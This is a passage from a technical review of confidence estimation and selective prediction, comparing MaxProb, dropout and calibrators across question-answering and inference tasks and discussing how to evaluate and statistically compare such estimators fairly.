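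The calibrator helped mainly by making confidence scores comparable across question sources. When MaxProb was about 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. Passage length helped the calibrator correct for this difference, probably because length varies between sources. Removing passage length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

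When Kamath and colleagues varied the mix of questions, the calibrator's advantage almost disappeared if all the questions came from SQuAD or all came from the unknown dataset. This helps explain why calibration looked less impressive in the 2022 study, which reported in-domain and out-of-domain results separately and so left little room for the calibrators to correct for differences between the two.

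The calibrator beat MaxProb on all 20 pairs, and its lead was larger when the known and unknown data were similar. Training the calibrator on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use snippets of web pages, helped it on the other. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, where questions require the model to combine several facts. A calibrator that relies on passage length could also fail on a new source whose passages are as long as SQuAD's.

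The ranking of methods changes again if the operator has examples from the new source. Kamath and colleagues found that adding those examples to the question-answering model's training data and using MaxProb gave an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.35, while using them to train a calibrator gave 17.87 (lower is better). The best use of a few thousand extra examples therefore depends on whether they come from the source the system will be used on.

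Neither the calibrator nor MaxProb was much good at recognising questions that the passage didn't answer. On SQuAD 2.0, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the calibrator scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, so a score that falls on unfamiliar text does little to separate them.

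### How much a better ranking could gain

Some errors can't be detected by any confidence score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* attributes the gap between a selective classifier and a perfect ordering of its predictions to label noise, limits of the model, poor ranking, the finite size of the test set, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

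A simpler split separates the part that a better score could remove. At a given coverage $c$, let "perfect" be the accuracy if every right answer came before every wrong one, "ideal" the accuracy if the inputs were in order of their true chance of a right answer, and "actual" the accuracy of the real system. Then

$$
\text{gap}(c)=
\underbrace{\text{perfect}(c)-\text{ideal}(c)}_{\text{beyond any score}}
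+\underbrace{\text{ideal}(c)-\text{actual}(c)}_{\text{ranking error}} .
$$

Suppose a model is certain to be right on half its inputs and has a 50% chance of being right on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%. At 75% coverage, a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, would have 100% accuracy. The best score possible without knowing which uncertain answers are correct would accept all the certain inputs and half the uncertain ones, for an accuracy of 83%. A bad score that accepted all the uncertain inputs and half the certain ones would reach only 67%, which is 33 points below the perfect ordering. Better ranking could close half of that gap, but no such score could close the rest.

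The paper's bound gives each cause a separate term. The list of causes is useful, but the bound doesn't hold as stated because one term is poorly defined. The term for the model's limits compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is 1, and these are the same whenever the model predicts 1. For example, a classifier might always predict 1 on data where every input has a 30% chance of being labelled 1. At 30% coverage, its gap is 0.70, but the terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 0.30.

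The experiments support several of the causes. Larger networks came closer to a perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car photos. Accuracy-coverage curves were lower for images that human annotators disagreed about more. The gap from a perfect ordering widened as the corruption of CIFAR-10 images grew more severe. According to the paper, the causes can overlap, since a larger network may improve both the predictions and their ranking.

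This may be one reason why different methods often score so similarly on familiar data. If most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous inputs, even the ideal score would gain little, and small random differences in training can decide which method comes first. A better estimator can help more on a task with a large ranking error. The paper suggests looking for such an error by training a second model to predict the first model's mistakes and checking whether it does better than the first model's own confidence. By that test, MaxProb left a lot of useful information unused on DNLI.

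### Limits on detecting unknown shifts

More training data from the original source can't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in several settings, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data from every possible source. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

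No detector can reliably separate two sources that overlap, meaning that they produce the same inputs. But detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose a detector trains on 10,000 animal photos from one nature reserve, and none shows a white deer. White deer might live in the reserve but be rare, or they might live only somewhere else. The training photos are the same in both cases, so the detector will classify a white deer the same way in both, and in one case it will be wrong. More photos might settle the question for deer, but other rare sights would still be missing.

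Fang and colleagues show that detectors based on fully connected neural networks can learn across all non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for that to help much. Learning is more feasible with a restricted set of sources, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

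In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the problem by letting the amount of training data depend on the source. They found that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs still doesn't guarantee that detection is possible, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes possible with further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between the two kinds of input.

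If that distance is $\tau$, a simple rule can accept any input within $\tau$ of some training example and reject the rest as unfamiliar. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, because all unfamiliar inputs are more than $\tau$ from every training example. It rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs all lie within a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough.

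In practice, it is hard to know whether the assumption holds. Photos from a new hospital may be very close to the training photos by any simple measure of distance and still cause many errors. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't show which of them the model could answer correctly. The SQuAD model of Kamath and colleagues got between 40% and 48% of questions right on four of the five other datasets and 18% on SearchQA. Choosing which of those answers to give would still have required a score that ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

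## How should confidence estimators be tested across tasks, and the results combined?

A good result on one dataset is weak evidence that an estimator will do well on another, because the loss, the data and the model can each change which estimator is best. Varshney and colleagues therefore recommended in 2022 that researchers test new methods on several tasks, with in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial data. Their recommendation leaves open how to run such a test fairly and how to combine the results. Combining them is difficult because the best estimator can depend on how the results are averaged. In the 2022 study's out-of-domain results, for example, dropout has the best average score, while the random-forest calibrator has the best average rank.

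### Three requirements and a procedure

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts around three requirements:

- One score should apply to every method and include any effect the method has on the model. Log loss, for example, fails this requirement because it works only for methods that output probabilities.
- The test data should cover varied sources of failure, from slight corruption to unknown classes.
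- The test should count the model's actual errors, not whether an input is unfamiliar.

They illustrate the last requirement with a classifier that tells apes from bears. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a kind missing from its training data, a test of out-of-domain detection would still reward a method for rejecting the image. The test would also reward keeping a familiar image that the classifier got wrong.

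The *probly* package from Hofman and colleagues runs many methods on the same base model with shared code, which removes many accidental differences between studies. But its ImageNet test of selective prediction uses ordinary test images, and its tests on unfamiliar images measure how well a method detects that they are unfamiliar. Neither measures how well a method finds errors on shifted data, so *probly* only half meets the third FD-Shifts requirement. Hofman and colleagues expect the field to need further evaluation schemes.

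As discussed earlier, tests of language models should also use a grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the confidence scores, and should compare models trained to abstain with other models at the same coverage.

Together, these proposals suggest the following procedure:

1. State what the system is for, what errors and abstentions cost, and what coverage or error limit it must meet.
2. Choose several tasks, each with in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial test data.
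3. Where possible, have every estimator score the same model's predictions.
4. Include a sound MaxProb baseline.
5. Tune all methods equally, and choose general settings on tasks that are not in the final test.
6. For each dataset, report accuracy, AUROC_f and selective risk at the intended coverage.
7. Apply the in-domain threshold to the other data, and report the coverage and risk that result.
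8. State what each method costs.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The intended use determines which results matter. Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a bank that screens loan applications. If its loan officers can review 20% of applications, the bank needs the lowest error rate at 80% coverage. If it has a strict error limit, it needs the highest coverage within that limit, which also determines how many officers it must employ. The best estimator may differ between the two cases.

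Each task should be tested on several out-of-domain sources, with results reported separately for each source. The 2022 tables give one out-of-domain average per model, so a reader can't tell whether a method helped on all five of the SQuAD model's question sets or only on one. A mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also worth testing if the deployed system will receive both.

People outside the developer may not know which data a large language model was trained on. Evaluators can instead define "in-domain" by the source of the data used to train the calibrator and set the threshold. Data from any other source are then out-of-domain for the selective system, even if the language model was trained on something similar.

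FD-Shifts shows why keeping the model fixed matters. Jaeger and colleagues used the same architecture for every method, but they chose the learning rate separately for each and used dropout when training the transformer that produced the dropout scores. On the CAMELYON tissue slides, the MaxProb and dropout models were both 99.6% accurate in-domain. On slides from another hospital, accuracy was 83.4% for the MaxProb model and 60.5% for the dropout model.

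The dropout model's lower accuracy explains much of its poor AURC on those slides, which was 304 (times 1000), compared with 62.5 for MaxProb. Dropout's ranking was also worse, but even a perfect ranking of its predictions would have given an AURC of about 91.

Some methods, such as ensembles and label smoothing, necessarily change the model. Evaluators can compare these methods as complete systems, then apply MaxProb to each changed model to see whether the method's own confidence score improves on MaxProb's.

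A sound MaxProb baseline uses a well-trained model, with 64-bit logits or temperature scaling to avoid the rounding problem described earlier. Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide whether to train the MaxProb network with dropout, so their baseline also received some tuning.

Unequal tuning can make one method look better than another that is equally good. Suppose that AURC (times 100) varies by chance between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If researchers try 20 settings of a new method and report the best result on the same data, that result will be about 0.9 points better than a typical setting's. This difference is larger than any of dropout's in-domain gains over MaxProb in the 2022 study.

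It is reasonable to tune each method on in-domain validation data, since an operator could do the same before launch, but not on the shifted test data, which the operator won't have. Settings recommended for general use, such as 30 dropout runs, need a stricter test on new tasks.

Gu and Hopkins chose settings on three tasks, with five trials per setting, before running the final comparison on six. Those six included the three tuning tasks, so only the other three tested whether the settings worked on new tasks.

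### What to report

Accuracy and AUROC_f together show whether a method improved the answers or the ranking. Selective risk at the intended coverage combines the two. If the intended use isn't known, AURC or AUGRC can serve as a summary.

The easiest way to compare how much computation methods need is to count training runs and model runs, since these counts don't depend on the machine. Pugnana and colleagues didn't report running times because they had spread the work over machines with different hardware.

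| Method | Extra training | Model runs per input | Extra labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | none | 1 | none |
| Dropout with 30 runs | none, if the model already uses dropout | 30, or 31 with a separate run for the answer | none |
| Ensemble of ten networks | nine more networks | 10 | none |
| Random-forest calibrator | one small model | 1 | a held-out set |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | none | 10, plus comparisons | none |

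Every method also needs labelled data to set a threshold that meets an error limit. Tuning took Pugnana and colleagues more than 15 days on some of the larger datasets.

Evaluators should also compare a method that needs many runs with other uses of the same computation. If an operator has enough compute for 30 runs of a small model, a single run of a much larger model with MaxProb may make fewer errors. Checking this requires a separate test, because a comparison that fixes the model excludes the larger one.

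### Keeping the threshold

AURC on shifted data assumes that the operator can choose a new threshold for those data. Often the operator keeps the old threshold, either because they don't know the data have changed or because they have no new labels. Two estimators with the same AURC can then behave very differently.

Suppose two estimators rank 1,000 unfamiliar inputs in the same order. The 300 most confident answers include 30 errors, and the 800 most confident include 280. Each estimator has a threshold that gave 80% coverage in-domain, but on these inputs only one estimator's scores fall sharply.

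| | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall | 300 | 30 | 30% | 10% |
| Scores stay high | 800 | 280 | 80% | 35% |

AURC, AUGRC and AUROC_f are identical for the two estimators because both rank the inputs in the same order. The estimator whose scores fall sends 700 inputs to staff who expected 200. The other keeps the workload as planned but accepts 280 wrong answers. Which is worse depends on the use, so a report should give both coverage and risk.

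Jaeger and colleagues tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on validation images still works on test images, using ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They chose the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, setting an error limit of 15%. On in-domain test images, the error rate exceeded the limit by a negligible amount at most. The guarantee began to fail as the images became more corrupted, and thresholds set with a less strict confidence level failed first.

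Pugnana and colleagues also transferred thresholds in their random-pixel test. They set the thresholds for 70% coverage on ordinary images, and the best method still answered about 15% of the random images.

### Means, ranks and regret

The out-of-domain results from 2022 show that which method ranks first can depend on how the results are summarized. The table gives AURC times 100 for all six models, with the same versions of dropout (30 runs) and the calibrator as the earlier table.

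| Model | MaxProb | Dropout | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 23.34 | 23.81 | **22.47** |
| MNLI | 16.48 | 16.18 | **14.16** |
| DNLI | 53.59 | 53.67 | **52.35** |
| QQP | 31.72 | **23.61** | 31.09 |
| MRPC | 40.46 | **38.21** | 39.82 |
| SQuAD | 46.73 | **44.35** | 45.93 |

Dropout and the calibrator each come first on three models. The next table shows regret, which is how much worse a method scores than the best of the three on the same row. For example, the calibrator's regret on QQP is 31.09 − 23.61 = 7.48.

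| Summary (lower is better) | MaxProb | Dropout | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AURC | 35.39 | **33.31** | 34.30 |
| Mean AURC without QQP | 36.12 | 35.24 | **34.95** |
| Mean rank | 2.67 | 1.83 | **1.50** |
| Worst-case regret | 8.11 | **2.02** | 7.48 |
| Worst-case regret without QQP | 2.38 | 2.02 | **1.61** |

Dropout's lead in mean score depends on its result on QQP. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns that in an average, an excellent result on one dataset can offset poor results on others, and that averages are meaningless if scores on different datasets aren't comparable. The mean is the right summary for a company that runs all six systems with equal traffic, if errors are equally harmful in each and all coverage levels are equally likely, but few benchmark readers are in that position.

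Ranks avoid the problem of comparing scores across datasets, but they ignore the size of the differences. Dropout loses to MaxProb by 0.08 on DNLI and beats it by 8.11 on QQP, but the two results affect Dropout's mean rank equally.

Mean ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Dropout and the calibrator each beat the other on three of the six models, so without MaxProb their mean ranks would be equal. The calibrator leads only because MaxProb beats dropout twice and never beats the calibrator. Adding dropout with ten runs, which is worse than dropout with 30 runs on all six models, reverses the order. Dropout with 30 runs keeps its mean rank of 1.83, while the calibrator's gets worse, from 1.50 to 2.00.

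The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Three of the six models do natural language inference, where the calibrator always does best. If we first average the ranks within each kind of task, so that inference, duplicate detection and question answering count equally, dropout has a better mean rank than the calibrator (1.56 against 1.67).

Worst-case regret suits someone who must choose a method before knowing the task and wants to avoid a large loss. Adding a new method can change the existing methods' worst-case regret only if the new one is the best on some task. For example, if a new method scored 45 on DNLI, dropout's worst-case regret would rise to 8.67 and the calibrator's would stay at 7.48, so the calibrator would become the safer choice. Like the mean, regret also compares AURC points across datasets.

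None of these summaries is right for every purpose. Researchers should publish the result for each dataset and choose their main summary before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their method.

### Seeds, intervals and significance tests

A difference between two methods may disappear when researchers retrain the model, draw new test inputs or move to new tasks, so each of these changes needs its own check. To check the effect of retraining, researchers repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Jaeger and colleagues used five training runs for most datasets, ten for the convolutional network on CAMELYON, where results were volatile, and only two for the same type of network on BREEDS.

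The comparison should be paired, meaning that both methods score the same trained model on the same inputs. Here are some invented AURC figures (times 100) for five seeds:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| New method | 5.9 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average gain is 0.22, with a paired 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.32. The interval is this narrow because a seed that produces a bad model hurts both methods, so subtracting one method's result from the other's on each seed removes most of that variation. If we treated the two methods' results as unrelated samples, the interval would run from −0.65 to 1.09, which looks inconclusive.

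Pairing also works for test inputs. Using a procedure called the bootstrap, researchers can draw a new test set from the old one with replacement, compute both methods' scores on it, record the difference, and repeat.

Neither kind of interval shows whether the gain would appear on another task. Demšar says the sample size for that question is the number of datasets, not the number of examples or repetitions. To compare two methods, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences in their scores by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method. For more than two, he recommends the Friedman test.

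The Friedman test checks whether mean ranks differ more than we would expect if all the methods were equally good. With $k$ methods, $N$ datasets and mean ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

$$
\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].
$$

The test statistic is 4.33 for the three methods and six models above. If the methods were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about one time in seven, so the difference between them is not significant.

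If the Friedman test does find a difference, the Nemenyi test can show which methods differ. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

$$
\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} .
$$

For three methods and a 5% significance level, $q$ is 2.343, so with six datasets a gap must be at least 1.35 to be significant. The largest gap in the example, between the calibrator and MaxProb, is 1.17. The gap between the calibrator and dropout is 0.33, which would need about 99 datasets to reach significance. Comparing each method only with MaxProb requires a smaller correction, but the required gap is still 1.29.

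Comparing only the calibrator and MaxProb leads to a different conclusion. The calibrator won on all six models. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on all six only 3.1% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level if this was the only comparison planned. If dropout was also a candidate, a simple correction for two comparisons lowers the threshold to 2.5%, and the result is no longer significant.

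Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the six results are independent, although any two of the three inference models share an out-of-domain test set.

Pugnana and colleagues made 100 bootstrap copies of each test set, ranked the 18 methods on every copy and used those rankings in the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. Copies of the same test set are not independent, because they share the same trained models and the same task. If the tests counted each copy as a separate dataset, as the description suggests, the gap between mean ranks required for significance was ten times too small. Most methods were still indistinguishable from the best. A corrected test would strengthen that conclusion but weaken the evidence that particular methods are worse.

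Gu and Hopkins's interval of 62% to 85% for how often dropout beats MaxProb is too narrow for a similar reason. If all ten seeds on each task gave the same result, there would be only six independent trials, and the interval would be roughly 40% to 100%. The right width is probably between these two extremes.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good, especially with only six tasks. Many small wins can also be strong evidence when taken together. Demšar imagines one method beating another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Counting only significant wins would make this a tie, although luck could hardly explain it. Reporting the size of each difference with its interval is better than sorting the differences into significant and not significant.

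### Diverse tests give less stable rankings

More varied tasks make a benchmark more informative but its overall ranking less stable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. Some benchmarks average scores across tasks, while others combine only the rankings from each task.

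Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to benchmarks that combine rankings. With three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.

Mean rank breaks the condition about A and B, as the example with ten-run dropout showed. Benchmarks that average scores avoid that problem, because adding a method doesn't change the other methods' means. But the averages depend on the scale of each task's scores. Dividing all the QQP scores by ten would leave the order of the methods on QQP the same, but the calibrator, not dropout, would then have the best mean.

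Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree and how much irrelevant changes affect its overall ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, those whose tasks disagreed more were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package from the same group, gives the examples of adding weak models and altering the measure in ways that shouldn't matter.

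These benchmarks rank models rather than confidence estimators, but the same reasoning should apply. If every task puts the methods in the same order, adding a weak method can't change the order of the others. If the tasks are split three to three, as they are between dropout and the calibrator, almost any change to the comparison can determine which method ranks higher.

Choosing similar tasks could make a ranking more stable, but the ranking would then apply only to tasks of that kind. For confidence estimators, it seems better to keep the diverse tasks and give up the single ranking. When a trivial change reverses the overall order of two methods, the useful information is in the results for each task. It is still worth removing each task and each weak method in turn and reporting whether the winner changes.

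### Why not test only the task at hand?

A company with one system might reasonably skip testing across tasks and compare a few estimators on its own data. This is usually better evidence for choosing a method than any benchmark, and it can take fewer labels than expected.

Suppose two estimators score the same predictions and each answers 80% of inputs. They mostly choose the same inputs, but each also answers 8% that the other declines. The error rate on the inputs that only one estimator answers is 15% for the better estimator and 25% for the other, so their selective risks differ by one percentage point. A test would need about 3,900 inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Inputs that both estimators answer or both decline don't affect the difference, so only the 16% on which they disagree, about 625 inputs, need labels.

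The objection is weaker when the data may change. A hospital's own past scans provide only one in-domain test, and some of the image methods that did best in-domain did worse than MaxProb on data from elsewhere. To test for this, the hospital would need scans from other sites, machines or years. If it can't get them, results from other hospitals are the best evidence available. Broader tests also help it choose which two or three estimators to try.

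Researchers who propose a new method, by contrast, usually want to claim that it will help people whose tasks they have never seen, and a test on one task can't support that claim.

### Is nearly best good enough?

A method can be a sensible default for most operators if it is always close to the best, even if it doesn't always beat the others. Worst-case regret measures the largest gap between a method and the best one. The table gives it for the three methods in each setting of the 2022 study, again in AURC points times 100.

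| Setting | MaxProb | Dropout | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 3.48 | 2.81 | **0.82** |
| Out-of-domain | 8.11 | **2.02** | 7.48 |
| Adversarial | **0.64** | 1.74 | 1.18 |

Each method is the safest in one setting. Dropout has the smallest worst-case regret across all three settings, at 2.81, so on this evidence it is the best default if there is enough compute for 30 runs per input.

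Whether a gap of 2.81 points counts as "nearly best" depends on the task. This gap comes from DNLI, where dropout's average error rate was 72% higher than the calibrator's. On DNLI's out-of-domain data, where every method scored above 50, the same gap would hardly matter. An operator should therefore state the largest acceptable loss in practical terms, such as one extra error per hundred answers at the intended coverage.

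A default can also fail on tasks it wasn't tested on. Dropout had a small worst-case regret on six BERT models but did worse than random on the medical coding task of Vazhentsev and colleagues.

MaxProb is a reasonable default for classifiers when computation is limited, although its out-of-domain regret of 8.11 shows that it can be far from the best. Operators have the least reason to rely on any default when they already have labelled data for setting a threshold. They can use the same data to compare MaxProb with one or two alternatives, as long as they keep some examples aside to check the final choice.
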